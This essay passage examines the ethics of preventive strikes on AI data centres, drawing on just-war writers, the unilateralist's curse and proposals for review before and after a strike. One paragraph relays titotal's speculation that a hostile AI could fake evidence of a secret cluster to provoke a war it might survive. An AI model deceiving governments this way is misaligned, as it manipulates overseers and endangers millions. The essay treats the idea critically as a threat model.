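Rodin adds what he calls the conspiracy paradox. Some defenders of preventive war say that a hostile intention together with active preparation is already a wrong that justifies force. By that standard, a published doctrine of preventive war would give the other side a right to strike first, because the doctrine is an intention to attack and the military plans that go with it are preparation. A coalition that announced its readiness to bomb rogue data centres would meet the standard better than an AI laboratory, which intends no attack. The coalition could reasonably answer that its threat is conditional and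 that a government within the limits has nothing to fear, provided the government believes this.

### The Chinese case for bombing American data centres

American companies build the most advanced AI, and China could cite Evan Hubinger, who works at one of them and puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. If the danger lies in the most capable systems, a Chinese official who accepted Yudkowsky's reasoning would first consider striking data centres in the United States.

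Anyone who accepts the reasoning should accept that conclusion, and MIRI's draft treaty allows action against any state. But an American government would not accept it, because it would regard Chinese missiles landing in Virginia as an attack, whatever reasons China gave. It could expect China to react the same way to an American strike.

American strategists have already discussed such strikes in public. In September 2026, Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published a report on how the United States might respond if China were about to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people at most intellectual work). His options run from diplomacy and espionage to preventive strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI systems, and he wants American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify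 a strike. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) covered the proposal, as did *鲁莽至极* ("Extremely Reckless", 2026) on the Chinese-language site 华侨网. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama* (2026), on the French site Developpez.com, quotes Stokes's judgement that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

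According to 华侨网, the aim is to stop China from building the technology first. This differs from Yudkowsky's reason, since a state that wants to win the race is willing to build the technology itself. But the target and the missiles would be the same, and China could not easily tell which reason the Americans had acted on. The site accused Stokes of using a hypothetical technology as a pretext for attacking civilian infrastructure.

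Luban allows a narrow exception to his rule. A state may attack a rogue government that glorifies violence, has a record of it and is arming itself, as Hitler's was in the 1930s. Only the likely victim may use this exception, and only against the threat of armed attack. Luban worries that a broader version would permit attacks on any state that chose to emit large amounts of greenhouse gas. An AI project is closer to that case than to Hitler's rearmament, because its makers need not wish anyone harm. Extending the exception to AI would also make the restriction to likely victims meaningless, since everyone is a likely victim of extinction and nearly two hundred governments could claim the right to strike.

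### Self-interest and false intelligence

A government can misjudge the danger of AI because one conclusion suits its interests. *If I Had a Rocket Launcher*, a commentary on self-defence in international law, assumes that self-interested states will look for the most favourable reading of a rule. A country that is behind in AI has a reason to find its rival's project dangerous, while the leader has a reason to consider its own project safe, and both may be sincere. Luban warns that if threats to prosperity could justify preventive war, Japan could have justified attacking Pearl Harbor, since it feared that the American navy would cut off its imports. A government that expected a rival's AI to ruin its economy might cite the risk of extinction to justify an attack.

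An official who wanted a higher probability could also get one by choosing a longer time span. Luban calculates that a 10 per cent yearly chance of attack adds up to 80 per cent in a little over fifteen years, which could make an unlikely attack look almost certain. A danger of 1 per cent a year, about what Hubinger's estimate implies, would take 160 years to reach the same level, and almost everything about AI would have changed by then.

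False intelligence can mislead a government with no such motive. The usual example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Shue notes that when weapons of mass destruction failed to turn up, John Bolton, then an American undersecretary of state, said that whether Iraq had possessed them "isn't really the issue" and pointed to the scientists Saddam Hussein had kept. Shue guesses that at least half the world's governments employ scientists who could build a nuclear weapon. Chips and machine-learning engineers are also common, so a coalition that cited only a country's ability to build dangerous AI could accuse almost any rich state.

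The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that winning agreement for another preventive war would be nearly impossible after Iraq. The United States attacked Iran in 2026 without such agreement. The mistake in Iraq seems to have damaged the country's credibility more than its willingness to act.

titotal suggested that a hostile AI could exploit the policy. It would not need to build a secret cluster in a nuclear-armed state, only to persuade the coalition that one was there. The coalition would demand that the government dismantle it, and the government, having nothing to dismantle, would appear to be defying the ban. titotal thought that an AI might welcome the resulting war if it could survive somewhere. This is speculative, since the AI would need power stations and chip factories that a nuclear war might destroy. But the deception doesn't require a superintelligence.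 A state that wanted two of its rivals to fight could forge the same chip orders and construction plans.

Even good intelligence produces many false alarms when secret projects are rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of suspicious sites house a secret project, and that analysts correctly flag 90 per cent of those sites but also wrongly flag 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 suspicious sites, they will flag 18 that house a project and 49 that do not, so only 27 per cent of the flagged sites house one. If the break-even escalation risk for a strike on a confirmed project is 0.8 per cent, it falls to about 0.2 per cent for a strike on a site that analysts have only flagged.

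### When the most alarmed government decides

Suppose that every government is honest, well informed and concerned only for humanity. Five of them estimate the danger of the same project at 0.5, 1, 1, 2 and 10 per cent. On the moderate assumptions about success and replacement, a strike with a 1 per cent escalation risk is worthwhile only if the danger exceeds 6.25 per cent. Four governments hold back, as would anyone who used the average estimate of 2.9 per cent. The fifth launches its missiles, and the consequences affect all five.

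Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this is a general problem. When any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, the member with the most favourable estimate of that step decides for the whole group, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. If each of *N* governments has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding that a harmful strike is worthwhile, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches it is

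1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

In the main example, the harm is as large as a typical error of judgement, so each decision-maker has about a 16 per cent chance of getting it wrong. The table compares this group with a more careful one whose members err 5 per cent of the time.

| Governments able to strike | Each errs 5% of the time | Each errs 16% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 16% |
| 4 | 19% | 50% |
| 9 | 37% | 79% |
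| 20 | 64% | 97% |

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and more have missiles that could hit a data centre in a neighbouring country. Their errors in judging AI risk would not really be independent, because intelligence agencies share reports and officials read the same experts. Shared evidence makes it less likely that one state will be wrong alone, but it can also lead states to make the same mistake, as the United States and Britain did about Iraq's weapons.

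The unilateralist's curse also supports the case for controlling AI. If twenty laboratories could each build a superintelligence, the most optimistic one would decide for everyone, even if the other nineteen were cautious. Supporters of strikes can fairly argue that the world already faces this problem and needs some way to stop that laboratory. But letting any frightened state bomb it would create the same problem among states, because the most alarmed one would decide for the rest.

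A veto creates the opposite risk, that a necessary strike is blocked. If each of the Security Council's five permanent members independently had a 16 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting such a strike, the chance of at least one veto would be 58 per cent, even before accounting for national interests. Majority voting guards against both errors. If nine governments each err 16 per cent of the time, independently, the chance that five or more make the same mistake is below 1 per cent. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty gives up this advantage because it lets a single member act, with the Executive Council reviewing the strike only afterwards.

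A government that has to decide alone can protect itself by requiring a larger apparent benefit before it acts. Bostrom and colleagues calculate, for one simple case with four decision-makers, that each should act only if the benefit appears larger than a typical error. An earlier version, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), also recommends deferring to laws and institutions that prevent lone action, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that Bostrom and colleagues themselves admit the historical record does not support their principle. Lone dissenters may well do more good than harm when they publish a discovery or leak a document, but the curse is worse for irreversible acts such as missile strikes.

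### Review before and after a strike

Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), propose allowing some preventive force while holding governments accountable for their mistakes. A state that wants to attack would first present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to have an impartial body examine the results afterward. If the body found that the danger was not real or that the force was disproportionate, the attacker would be penalized. If it found that the danger was real, the states that had opposed the attack could be penalized instead. To stop a powerful state from refusing to pay, the scheme could require it to deposit money in advance. If the Council blocked the attack, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures.

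Before striking a data centre, the coalition would have to file its estimates of the project's danger and of the escalation risk. It should also commit to claims that investigators could check after the strike, such as the number of chips, the size of the training run and what the engineers had been told to build. Records of electricity use and chip purchases would show whether the cluster had existed. These checks would catch errors like the mistaken belief in 2003 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

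The penalties would do little to prevent either catastrophe. If a government wrongly blocks a strike and AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to punish it, and an attacker whose strike starts a nuclear war is unlikely to care about its deposit. Penalties would work mainly against strikes that hit a harmless project and brought no retaliation, a mistake common enough to be worth deterring. But with no effective penalty for wrongly blocking a strike, the scheme would favour restraint.

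Another difficulty is that the coalition of democracies would exclude China. China's rivals could overrule its veto and authorise an attack on a Chinese cluster, while China would have no comparable way to authorise one on an American cluster. This is close to the one-sided permission that makes rivals fear each other. Banta (2018) criticises proposals of this type more generally, arguing that error and abuse would survive the safeguards and could make the proposals more harmful than the threats they are meant to address.

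Any review also takes time. Buchanan and Keohane acknowledge this trade-off, noting that Britain and France had better evidence against Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but that stopping it had become much harder. Most AI projects would leave time for a review. A large data centre takes many months to build and a large training run takes weeks or months more, so a standing panel could start work when the chips arrived. Suppose that a month of inspection reduced the strike's chance of success by a tenth but raised the chance that a flagged project was real from 27 to 80 per cent. The break-even escalation risk would rise from 0.2 to nearly 0.6 per cent, so the inspection would be worth the delay.

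The hard case is a system that starts improving itself rapidly during training and might escape control within days. No panel could hold a proper inquiry in that time. Bombing might also come too late, since the system could already have copied itself elsewhere. But there may still be a short period in which a strike would work, and a rule that always required review would prevent a state from striking before that period ended.

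### When a ban on strikes costs more

Luban considers the objection that his rule begs the question by assuming that a permission would cause too many wars. If the alternative is a larger war later, allowing more small ones might reduce the total. The objection is much stronger when the alternative is extinction. Suppose that a general permission led to ten mistaken strikes, each with a 0.5 per cent risk of escalating to nuclear war. Together they would create about a 5 per cent chance of nuclear war and kill some 250 million people in expectation. The permission would still save lives on balance, in expectation, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 3 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 90 per cent could easily believe that it would, but someone who puts it at 5 per cent would have to believe that letting states bomb each other's data centres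 removes more than three-fifths of that risk.

Opponents of preventive war leave room for such a case. Shue thinks striking first may be right when the evidence of an imminent attack is compelling and waiting would leave the victim unable to resist. Extinction clearly meets the second condition. Dipert (2006) defends a few preventive wars outright and argues that their justification depends on what the attacker can know. But a government that believes extinction is near will also believe its evidence is compelling, so an exception for desperate cases requires someone else to judge the evidence.

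Yudkowsky's proposal partly meets this demand, because it relies on allies enforcing a shared agreement rather than on each worried state acting alone. Several governments would have to be persuaded, which weakens the unilateralist's curse if they decide together. The rule would also bind the United States as much as China. A published limit on computing power satisfies Shue's requirement that a state threatening preventive attack make it unmistakable who is at risk, since a government can count its chips more easily than it can prove that it is not a rogue state.

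However, Shue also wants the line to stay fixed, whereas Yudkowsky wanted the limit to fall as algorithms improved. A data centre that was legal when a country built it could become a target a few years later. A coalition could soften this by giving long notice and paying for closed facilities, but some dangerous hardware would then run for longer.

Calling a group of states a coalition also does not guarantee that they represent anyone else. If a few nuclear-armed allies are enough, China and Russia could form their own coalition and declare American laboratories in breach of its limits. The answer to Luban is convincing only for a coalition that includes both leading AI powers and closes its own large projects first. No such coalition exists yet, and Stokes's report concerns what one of those powers might do to the other without one.
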